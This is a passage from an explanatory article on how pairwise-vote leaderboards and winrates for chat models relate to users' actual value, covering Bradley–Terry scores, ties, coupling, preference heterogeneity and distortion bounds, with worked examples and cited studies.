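| Weighted winrate | 10 points on twelve tasks, 0 on the thirteenth |
| Value to users | 10 points on twelve tasks, no answer on the thirteenth |

Users gained more in total from the model that maximised the weighted winrate, but it still wasn't ideal for them. A worthless answer and no answer both earn a weighted winrate of zero, even though users sometimes choose the worthless answer by mistake.

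For every pair of models, a second simulation computed which task each developer would improve next. Weighted winrates always led to at least as large a gain for users as ordinary winrates. Donahue and Raghavan also construct a case where weighted winrates do worse, but they prove that, with two models and two tasks, this can happen only when improving one of the models on either task would harm users.

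Both simulations calculate what developers should do if they follow a given measure, not what real developers have done. They also assume that users can switch models between tasks. Caoui notes that, according to Demirer and colleagues, most firms send the vast majority of their requests to one model. Such a firm gets the same total value from a model worth 12 on one task and 0 on another as from a model worth 6 on each, but the specialised model gives it nothing on the second task. Donahue and Raghavan accept that specialisation may be undesirable when users can consider only a few models.

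Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, question whether competition for wins must make models alike. In their theory, developers invest in skills to raise their average winrate, and some can improve a given skill with less investment than others. Developers can end up with identical models if they are all equally good at building every skill, but they can specialise if each has a large enough advantage in a different one. In one example, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own speciality as its rival would, and neither gains by investing in the other's.

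Raman and colleagues also examined data from Arena and OpenRouter and found that developers improved more in categories where they trailed competitors, which makes models more alike, but kept advantages in particular categories. More models were competing near the top, and usage had spread across more developers. These findings suggest that the pressure Donahue and Raghavan describe is real but not strong enough to make models interchangeable. They don't show how different the models would have been if leaderboards had measured value instead.

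A weighted winrate also needs a value for every answer that users choose. Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking users for a score from 1 to 10 or a star rating, but acknowledge that people often rate inaccurately. This is especially serious here because the values have to be comparable across requests, and star ratings may not be if users judge each answer against answers to similar requests.

Multiplying a winrate by an average rating requires a scale on which zero means no value, while averaging the ratings doesn't. Suppose users choose model A 60% of the time and rate those answers 3 stars on average, and choose model B 40% of the time and rate those answers 4.2 stars. Model A then scores higher, 1.8 to 1.68. If the same 1-to-5 star scale is renumbered 0 to 4, each average drops by one and model B scores higher, 1.28 to 1.2, although users' judgments haven't changed.

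| Scale | A's weighted winrate | B's weighted winrate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 stars | 0.6 × 3 = 1.80 | 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.68 |
| Same ratings, relabelled 0 to 4 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 | 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28 |

Assigning different numbers to the stars reverses the ranking, although nobody's opinion has changed. Whitfill and Slocum avoid needing a zero point by asking how much a person would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, but that person still has to put a number on the difference.

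## What happens when a model's answers vary from one try to the next?

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same request from the same user can get answers of different value. Suppose model A's answer is always worth 3, while model B's is worth 4 on 60% of tries and 0 on the other 40%. B wins 60% of comparisons, but its answers are worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average.

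B's winrate doesn't depend on how bad its bad answers are. If those answers were worth 2.9, B would average 3.56 and be the better model. If they did serious harm and were worth −100, B would average −37.6. B would win 60% of comparisons in both cases.

### The average, the worst case and the best of several tries

The average matters most to a user who makes many similar requests and uses each answer as it comes. Over 100 requests, A's answers are worth 300 in total and B's are worth about 240.

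The worst case matters more when one bad answer, such as a wrong dose of a medicine, can do damage that later good answers can't repair. A small test can miss such failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 1% of tries, ten tries will all look fine about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

The best of several tries matters to a user who can recognise a good answer and ask again, for example when she wants a slogan. B gives her at least one good answer in two tries 84% of the time, so the better of the two is worth 0.84 × 4 = 3.36 on average, more than A's 3. She needs the second try 40% of the time, so B stays ahead as long as the time and effort of asking again take less than 0.9 off the answer's value to her. If she can't tell a good answer from a bad one, asking again doesn't help, and B's answers are still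 worth 2.4 on average.

The probability of winning is the right target when only the order matters. If two people enter slogans in a contest with one prize, a narrow win is as good as a large one. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) makes the same point about random quantities in general, and recommends other ways of ranking them when the size of the difference matters.

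### Winrates can run in a circle

When answers vary, model A can beat model B most of the time, B can beat model C most of the time, and C can beat A most of the time. The statistician Bradley Efron invented four dice that illustrate this kind of cycle. Each die represents a model, and each roll represents the value of one answer.

| Die | Faces | Average | Beats two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
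| W | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | X |
| X | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Y |
| Y | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | Z |
| Z | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | W |

W beats X whenever W rolls a 4, and X beats Y whenever Y rolls a 2. Averages can't form a cycle like this, because if one number is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third.

A Bradley–Terry fit hides the circle. If all six pairs of dice meet equally often, Y gets an Elo-style score about 10 points above X and Z, and W gets one about 10 points below them. These scores imply winrates between 47% and 53% for every pair. But in four of the six pairs, one die wins two-thirds of the time, and W and X each usually beat a die with a higher score.

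The scores also depend on which pairs of models are compared. The order above happens to match the averages, but W would move from last place to first if nobody compared it with Z, the opponent it does worst against. A leaderboard that compares some pairs more often than others could have the same problem. Some loss of detail is inevitable because the Bradley–Terry model uses n − 1 free numbers to describe n(n − 1)/2 winrates, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes.

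Circles can also appear by chance. Rubinstein and Segal (2011) proved in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* that when a person compares three options by sampling each one once per comparison, the results form a circle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. If every comparison were a coin flip, three identical models would form a circle 25% of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) also found that small samples can produce circles when eight language models played Werewolf, a game of deception. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles on average, but the full set of results contained none.

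Votes on chat answers contain a small circular part. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 32 Chatbot Arena models and found that circular patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds of winning, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone. Varying answers may not have caused these patterns, because combining different requests and voters can also produce them. The Bradley–Terry model still fitted the votes well, so results like those from the dice are possible but not usual on a leaderboard.

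### Giving two models the same luck

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then selects one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of the same model can therefore give different answers to the same request, and one copy will win some comparisons by luck.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose giving all the models in a test the same random numbers. They call this coupling. Two identical models then give identical answers and always tie. Coupling changes how the models' answers are paired for comparison, but not how often each model gives each answer.

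Suppose a request has one good and one bad answer, and model A gives the good one 50% of the time and model B 40%. If they answer independently, A wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, when it gives the good answer and B gives the bad one, and B wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. If they are coupled, they share random numbers, and any number that leads B to the good answer also leads A to it. A then wins 10% of the time, B never wins, and they tie the other 90%. Collecting more data would not remove the difference between the independent and coupled winrates, because they measure different things.

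With three or more models, the choice can change the ranking. In an example by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two requests, and a tie counts as a win for neither model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers to request 1 | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Good answers to request 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Average winrate, independent | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 |
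| Average winrate, coupled | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |
| Average winrate with ties as half, either method | 0.5038 | 0.4963 | 0.5000 |

When the models answer independently, model 1 is the most accurate but has the lowest winrate. It still wins more often than it loses against each of the others, by 15.4% to 14.4% against model 2 and by 15.5% to 15.0% against model 3. Models 2 and 3 have higher winrates because they tie less often with each other than with model 1, which gives each of them more wins.

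The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows that the reversal disappears when ties count as half a win. If answers are only right or wrong, and A and B are right with probabilities p_A and p_B, then

A's wins − B's wins = p_A(1 − p_B) − p_B(1 − p_A) = p_A − p_B.

A winrate with ties as half is always ½ plus half this difference, so

A's winrate = ½ + (p_A − p_B)/2.

The formula also holds with coupling, because coupling removes the same number of wins from both models. So the average winrate ranks models by accuracy whichever method the evaluator uses.

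With more than two levels of quality, the reversal can happen even without ties. In the example at the start of this section, answers were worth 0, 3 or 4, and B won 60% of comparisons despite its lower average. Coupling can also matter again. Suppose that dice W and Y share one roll, which picks a position in each die's list of faces.

| How the dice are rolled | W beats Y |
|---|---|
| Separately | 44% |
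| One roll, with W's 4s matched to Y's 2s | 67% |
| One roll, with the highest faces of each die matched | 33% |

Y has the higher average throughout. Nothing about either die has changed except which of its faces meet which of the other's.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared six versions of Meta's Llama models on 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the models answered independently, the winrates of an 8-billion-parameter model (0.386) and a compressed copy of it (0.383) were too close to separate. With coupling, the winrates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the original was clearly ahead. Coupling didn't reverse the order of any two models.

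With enough data, luck averages out, and an ordinary winrate measures how often one model's fresh answer beats another's. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that a model's lead in ordinary tests may not be genuine because it depends on randomness. A coupled winrate compares answers generated with shared random numbers. Ordinary users don't get answers that way, so it isn't clearly closer to their experience. The stronger argument for coupling is that it saves data. It leaves the average difference between two models unchanged but makes it easier to measure, because chance raises or lowers both models' scores together. In tests with known answers, coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models were very similar, but it made almost no difference when they were very different. The method as tested also requires models that use the same set of tokens.

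### What a tie can mean

Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong. In the Elo system, a model's score changes after each vote by

K × (result − expected result),

where K sets the size of the change and a tie counts as a result of 0.5. If A leads B by 100 points, its expected result is 0.64. With K = 20, a tie costs A 2.8 points and gives B 2.8, so their scores move closer together.

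Tang and colleagues tested whether counting ties improves the scores. They went through the votes in three Arena datasets in order and used the current scores to predict each result, including ties. Ignoring ties when updating the scores raised the share of correct predictions by a relative 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. For example, the Bradley–Terry version improved from 46.3% to 47.3% on votes about search tools. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help, so counting ties seems to have made the scores slightly worse. They also found that ties were more common on very easy requests and about 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where two good models often give the same answer.

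Ties still matter for measuring value, even if they don't help predict votes. Suppose models A and B tie on 90 easy requests, and A wins eight of the ten hard ones. Without the ties, A's winrate is 80%, which describes the hard requests well. But a user who sends all 100 requests gets equally good answers from either model on 90 of them, so the average difference between the models should count those 90 as zeros.

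Similar answers also produce ties. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that in 1.8 million Arena votes, 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, against 35% between unrelated models. Even when gaps in score were similar, related models usually tied more often than unrelated ones. This supports Tang and colleagues' view that a tie is not simply a sign of equal strength.

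When people chose a winner between related models, they favored the stronger one more often than Bradley–Terry scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, compared with the 60.3% predicted from the two models' results against other models. For versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, but only 1.19 times as large when ties counted as half a win.

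Bakshi and colleagues explain this with shared noise. If the noise in how people value two models' answers is normally distributed, then

winrate = Φ(average difference / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, σ is the standard deviation of the noise for each model, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' noise. Related models share many quirks, so ρ is high and most of the noise cancels out. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.47 turns a 70% winrate into 76%, with no change in the average difference. A developer who sees a new version beat the old one 76% of the time therefore can't assume that it has improved more than a version that beats an unrelated rival 70% of the time. The votes don't show whether the noise is shared because the answers are alike or because voters differ in taste. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

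An even split of votes is as ambiguous as a tie. In Xing's theory,

log-odds of choosing A = habit + attention × (value of A − value of B),

where habit covers influences such as the order of the answers. If habit is zero, a difference of 0.1 with attention of 1 gives A 52.5% of the votes, and so does a difference of 10 with attention of 0.01. In the first case the answers are almost equally good. In the second, one is much better and voters rarely notice why. Votes alone can't distinguish the two cases, however many there are.

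### The same person on another day

People's judgments can also change when the answers stay the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They measured stability as the share of times a person made their more common choice. In the larger study, with 52 people, stability was at least 99% in three clear cases but 86–88% in three controversial ones.

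This measure makes people look more consistent than a simple repeat test would. Someone who chose at random ten times would score about 62% on average. If everyone were 86% stable, two choices by the same person in the same case would match about 76% of the time. Choices matched 68.0% of the time in the small repeat test of chat answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Boerstler and colleagues found little evidence that carelessness made people change their answers. In the controversial cases, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Many reversals in chat comparisons could likewise be between answers that the user values almost equally. To avoid unstable choices, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on pairs where people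 had called one answer "much better", which makes the test data cleaner but leaves out the close cases.

Users' judgments sometimes change over time because their preferences have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI developers should separate legitimate changes in people's moral views from those caused by inattention or bias. A user who is learning to program may prefer long explanations in March and short ones in June. If she judges the same pair in six sessions and chooses A, A, A, B, B, B, her preference has probably changed. If she chooses A, B, A, B, B, A, she is more likely to be undecided. Two sessions aren't enough to tell these patterns apart, because either pattern could produce one A and one B.

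### Separating varying answers from varying judgments

If B wins 60% of comparisons on a request, there are at least two possible reasons. B's answers may vary, as in the example at the start, while the user always recognises the better one. Or each model may give the same answer every time, and the user may be unsure which is better and pick B's 60% of the time. With only one comparison for each pair of answers, we can't tell these two situations apart.

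To separate variation in the models' answers from variation in a person's choices, a developer can collect several answers from each model to the same request and pair them up. The same person then judges each pair twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first choice. If only the answers vary, she makes the same choice both times. If only her choices vary and she picks model B's answer 60% of the time, her two choices differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs.

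Most real cases fall in between. Let w be the chance that she picks B's answer in a particular pair. When there are no ties, the variance of a single vote splits into two parts:

total variance = average of w(1 − w) + variance of w between pairs.

The first part of the variance comes from her judgment and the second from variation in the answers. If she picks B from a given pair with probability w, her two choices on that pair differ with probability 2w(1 − w), so half the share of pairs on which she changes her choice estimates the first part. If B wins 60% of votes, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she changes her choice on 20% of pairs, her judgment accounts for 0.10 and the answers for the other 0.14. With only one comparison per request, neither part can be estimated, and the total also includes differences between requests.

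Ratings can be split in the same way. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each, and had the same five models score every answer from 1 to 10. Leaving aside differences in leniency between judges, the variance of a model's average score is

requests/n + answers/(nm) + judging/(nmk),

where n is the number of requests, m is the number of answers to each and k is the number of judges per answer. The words stand for the variance from each source. For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, these were 1.53 for requests, 0.27 for answers and 1.49 for judging, which includes some judges liking particular answers more than others do. The formula shows what a developer would gain from different ways to spend 400 judgments.

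| Requests | Answers per request | Judges per answer | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 80 | 5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

Adding new requests reduces all three kinds of noise, so a developer who wants only an overall average or winrate should usually collect one judgment on each of many requests. Repeats are worthwhile when the developer wants to know why results vary. If the model's answers cause the variation, the developer can try to make the model more consistent, but if the judgments cause it, clearer instructions or more judges may help.

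Studies differ on whether scores vary more because of the answers or the judging, partly because they repeat different things. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new answers added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeated scoring by the same three LLM judges. Zhu and colleagues compared different judges and found that, for all five models, the judges' leniency varied more than the answers did. For two of the models, the estimated variance between answers was zero. Yagubyan attributed 44.7% of the variance in single scores to noise in judging in his repeated scoring test. A panel of judges averages out much of this noise, which helps explain why repeated scoring added so little variance in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. All three studies used LLM judges to score answers, so they don't show how much each source contributes when people choose between answers.

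## What do the two measures show when users want different things?

Votes can also split because users disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 100 users compare models A and B. Sixty prefer A, whose answers are worth 1 unit more to each of them. The other forty prefer B, whose answers are worth 5 units more to each of them. A's winrate is 60%, but the average difference is

(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4,

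so B is ahead by 1.4 units per user.

The winrate counts every user equally, however much they care about the result, while the average gives more weight to users who care more. That extra weight makes sense only if a unit stands for the same amount of value to everyone. If a unit for B's supporters were worth less than 0.3 times as much as one for A's supporters, A would be ahead on average too.

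### Why rescaling the scores doesn't settle the question

A developer might try to make a point mean the same amount for every rater by rescaling each person's scores, for example by setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. This removes differences in how leniently people rate and how much of the scale they use, but it also removes real differences in how much they care. A user may spread her scores widely because she tends to use more of the scale or because she has more at stake, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

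Different rescaling rules can also favour different models. Suppose the sixty users give A a 2 and B a 1, and the forty give A a 1 and B a 6.

| Treatment of scores | A's lead among the 60 | A's lead among the 40 | A's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −5 | −1.4 |
| Each user's scores run from 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Each user's scores add up to 1 | 0.33 | −0.71 | −0.09 |

With only two models, the second rule puts every user's two ratings exactly 1 apart, so the difference in average ratings depends only on how many users prefer each model.

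Theorists of voting often use the third rule because, as *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) explains, no voting rule has a meaningful guarantee without some assumption about people's values. The third rule makes proofs possible, but it isn't a finding about people. Calibration questions, such as those Benjamin and colleagues use in well-being surveys, are better evidence of how someone uses a scale, but even they can't show whether the same answer is worth more to one person than to another.

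### One score for users who disagree

Leaderboards usually fit one Bradley–Terry strength per model to everyone's votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what this does when the votes depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data used to fit the scores, such as the voter's identity or the standard she applied.

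They prove that the fitted strengths rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average winrate against the others. The proof assumes that there are unlimited votes and that every pair is compared equally often. The following example has three models and two groups of users who always choose the answer they value more.

| Model | Value to 60 users | Value to 40 users | Average value | Borda count |
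|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and is worth over four times as much on average. B still has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 53 points ahead of A on the Elo-style scale, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time, though it actually wins only 40%. If nobody had tested C, A would rank first.

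Borda count is itself a kind of rescaled average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces the value each user gives an option with the option's percentile among all that user's options, then averages the percentiles. In the table, A would get the same Borda count if the sixty users valued it at 1.1 instead of 10.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns from their votes to leave the grants out. This spares most users a small inconvenience but deprives a minority of information they badly need. Average value would favour mentioning the grants, but the researchers don't consider it ideal either. They warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

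Fitted scores rank options by average value if each user's departure from the average is independent across options and follows the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each. This condition fails when one model divides users and another is acceptable to everyone.

No other method of analysing the votes can solve this problem in general, because the votes don't record how strong each preference is. In the opening example, the votes would be the same if the forty users preferred B by only 1 unit, but A would then be ahead by 0.2 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning comparisons into scores will rank the options wrongly for some population, even with unlimited votes. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns the same problem within one person.

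Votes can at least show that people are applying different standards. The researchers fitted a model that estimates a range of values for each answer instead of one number. They trained it on votes about helpfulness, on votes about harmlessness, and on both sets mixed without labels. Differences between answers explained 89% of the estimated variation for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the mixture.

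### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = average value of the best option / average value of the option chosen from the votes.

A distortion of 2 means users get half the value they could have had. The researchers look for the worst distortion that any population could produce. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the gap in strength between two answers is β times the gap in their value to her, so a high β means users reliably choose the answer worth more to them.

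If each user votes once and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with infinitely many users. Borda count can do worse than this, but never worse than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
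| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Pairwise votes lose more information about the strength of users' preferences as users become more reliable, because strength can be inferred only from how often users mistakenly vote for the response they like less. When users make almost no errors, they vote for the response they prefer nearly every time, whether the preference is strong or weak.

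Models can have equal winrates even when their average values differ, as in a population similar to the one in the proof. Let β be 5. Suppose 20% of users value model A at 1 and every other model at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other model at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for A. The majority has only a weak preference for the other models, so it still votes for A 38% of the time. A therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons, as does every other model, and no analysis of single votes could detect that A is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08.

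Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena because its ranking matches Borda count when all pairs of models are compared equally often. When β is large, the top-ranked model's average value could be about 1/β that of another model on the list. The gap could be even larger when some pairs are compared more often than others, as happens on Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

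Another rule, Maximal Lotteries, achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat its picks more than half the time. Part of the possible loss therefore comes from Borda count rather than from using comparisons, though a lottery is an awkward substitute for a ranking. All these bounds describe the worst possible population, and a typical one may lose much less. They also assume that the noise in people's votes reflects differences in value, which Whitfill and Slocum dispute.

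### More information about each user

Several votes from the same user on the same comparison would show how strongly she feels. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many votes a developer would need. If a user chooses model A in W out of d comparisons on one task, one of their methods estimates her preference for A as

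(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β,

where H_k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 is 0. With one vote, every user who chooses A counts the same. With three, a user who chooses A every time counts 1.83/β and one who chooses it twice counts 0.5/β, so the stronger preference gets almost four times the weight.

The number of repeats needed to rank models by average value grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. In simulations, one method that randomly varies the number of repeats used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average. Repeats with real users would be less useful if people remembered their first vote, because the theory requires independent choices. Repeats are also rare. Aiyer and Shao note that by January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Response times might also help, since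 people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, combining choices with response times can reduce distortion to 1.

A developer who knows something about its users can also give different groups different answers. If half of users value only short answers and half value only long ones, any single style serves only half of them, while giving each group its own style serves everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for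 a method that ignored groups. The gain depends on choosing groups whose members share tastes.

### How different are users' rankings?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. On average, a user's own Bradley–Terry ranking correlated at only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes. The paper concludes that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

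However, when they computed Elo scores from the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43, so the difference must come from the scoring method. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo scores smooth personal rankings towards the overall ranking. But a user's personal Elo scores start out equal and are calculated only from her own votes, so they shouldn't resemble the overall ranking unless her votes tend to agree with it.

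Noise could explain much of the gap between the Elo correlation of 0.43 and a perfect correlation. There were 20 models and an average of 59 requests per user, so each model appeared in about six of a typical user's comparisons. Even if all users had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, six votes per model would leave a standard error of roughly 150 points in each personal score. The correlation between personal and true scores would then be only about 0.55, or about 0.4 for a user with 25 votes.

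This kind of noise doesn't explain a correlation of 0.04. A more likely cause is that the Bradley–Terry fit is unreliable with so few votes. For instance, a model that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting strength, so its score depends on the software's settings.

The study has some better evidence of personal taste. It predicted users' scores for each model from the topics and style of their requests. Compared with predicting the average score across all users, this reduced error by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores, though the test covered only 18 users. Splitting each user's votes in half would be a more direct test. If tastes are personal, the two halves should agree with each other more than either agrees with an equally small sample of other people's votes.

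*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looks for disagreement between groups in about 89,000 Arena votes and reports that roughly 70% of decisive votes are cancelled by someone else's opposite vote on the same pair of models. This alone is weak evidence that users have different tastes. If every pair split 65 to 35, 70% of votes would cancel even if all the disagreement came from noise or from differences between requests.

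Their results by language are more informative. Rankings from votes in one language or language family separated the models much more sharply than rankings from random groups of votes. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 in Afro-Asiatic languages. But some groups had as few as 50 votes, and the researchers tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, which makes rankings from small groups look better than they are.

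Moondra and colleagues also found five rankings that together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it predicts the winner with enough confidence, and a vote counts as covered if any of the five does this. A sufficiently confident ranking and its exact reverse would therefore cover every decisive vote, so high coverage doesn't prove that users fall into five groups. The data don't identify voters, so the researchers treat every vote as a separate user.

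### Judging style and demographics

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* follows individual people, although most of them voted only a few times. Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants, recruited them through its own platform. By June 2026, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States had talked to pairs of anonymous models about topics of their choice. They compared the models on four aspects, including task performance and trust, and then picked an overall winner.

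Prolific sorted the decisive votes by how the four aspects related to the overall choice.

| Judging style | Share of votes | Likelihood of using the winner again, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every aspect favoured the winner | 42% | 4.52 |
| Some aspects favoured the winner and the rest were tied | 41% | 4.40 |
| At least one aspect favoured the loser | 17% | 4.27 |

Prolific identified finer patterns within these three styles. A person who had shown one of these patterns was on average 2.7 times as likely to show it again as would be expected by chance, even with other models and topics. This consistency may reflect how people weigh an answer's qualities. It may also reflect how they fill in forms, since a participant in a hurry could mark the same model as better on every question.

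Demographics were almost unrelated to judging style. Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one, was about 0.05. Prolific summarizes this as demographics explaining about 1% of how people judge, but that figure is for how much people wrote in optional comments.

Small individual differences can still change the order of a leaderboard. Some models rank three to four places higher in one country than in the other, because many models are so close that a slight difference in preferences across thousands of votes reorders them. In an earlier release with 27 models, Prolific's *HUMAINE* found more disagreement between age groups than between ethnic or political groups, but not enough to change the top of the ranking much.

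People with a stable judging style also may not have a stable taste in models. Prolific predicted people's choices from the conversations about 66% of the time, and adding a person's earlier judgments improved this by only about one percentage point. Those judgments were more useful for predicting whether the person would call a tie. People in this study may therefore differ more in how readily they pick a winner than in which answers they like. Prolific has not yet asked people to repeat the same comparisons, so it can't tell how much of the third it failed to predict is noise.

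Prolific concludes that developers should measure people's psychology and attitudes, which would suit a company that sells access to people. Its finding that demographics explain little is less convenient, since it also sells demographic samples. Outsiders can't fully check the analysis because Prolific doesn't publish the conversations.

### Leaderboards that represent groups

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking that serves large groups with shared tastes instead of one average user. In its example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, although the 40% like those three least. The paper also constructs a second population with the same winrate for every pair, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The same top three suits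 this second population, but winrates can't be used to distinguish it from the first.

The proposed remedy is a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same model outside the list to every model on it. In the first population, the list of a, b and c is unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f makes the list stable because it then includes each user's favourite. A ranking is stable if its top k models form a stable list for every k.

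To find such a list, the method collects several comparisons from each user and works in rounds. It first picks a set of models that serves many users well, then sets those users aside and picks a smaller set for the rest. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

The mathematical guarantee is weak because it allows about 16/k of users to prefer an excluded model, which is a real limit only when the list has more than 16 models. For a full ranking, the best version of the guarantee is four times looser. The method did much better in a simulation of 20 models with preferences based on Arena's request categories. Haghtalab and colleagues found that when users within each category had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the 1/k condition for the top four or five models, while both of their own rankings met it at every cut-off. When tastes within categories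 varied widely, the Bradley–Terry ranking met it too.

The theory assumes that each user always ranks the models in the same order, whatever she asks. The method also has to choose which models each user compares next, so a developer can't apply it to votes already collected. And it still uses only ordinal information, so a group that slightly prefers a model left off the list counts as much as an equally large group that badly needs it. This makes the method better suited to drawing up a shortlist for users to try than to finding the model with the highest average value.

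## Can people say how much better one answer is?

Developers can infer how much a user gains from the better answer by looking at how lopsided the votes are, or they can ask people directly to state the gain in words or as an amount of money.

### Inferring size from the share of votes

The Bradley–Terry model turns a larger majority into a larger gap in strength. This gap is also proportional to the gap in value if people's mistakes follow a particular pattern. Suppose a person's impression of each answer is its value plus random noise, and she picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the noise in each impression is independent and always follows the same Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with spread s, she picks A with probability

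P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)/s)),

which means that

v_A − v_B = s × ln(P / (1 − P)).

We can therefore use vote shares to compare the sizes of two differences only if s is the same in both comparisons. But s can differ between the two corrections in Whitfill and Slocum's objection, one to an obvious spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. With the numbers below, both corrections win 98% of votes, although one is worth 500 times as much as the other.

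| Correction | Difference in value | Noise (s) | Log-odds of winning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 98% |
| Dangerous advice | 100 | 25 | 4 | 98% |

If s were 1 in both cases, the version with corrected spelling would win only 55% of votes. But almost everyone can see that it is better, even if the difference matters little to them, so the noise in that comparison must be small.

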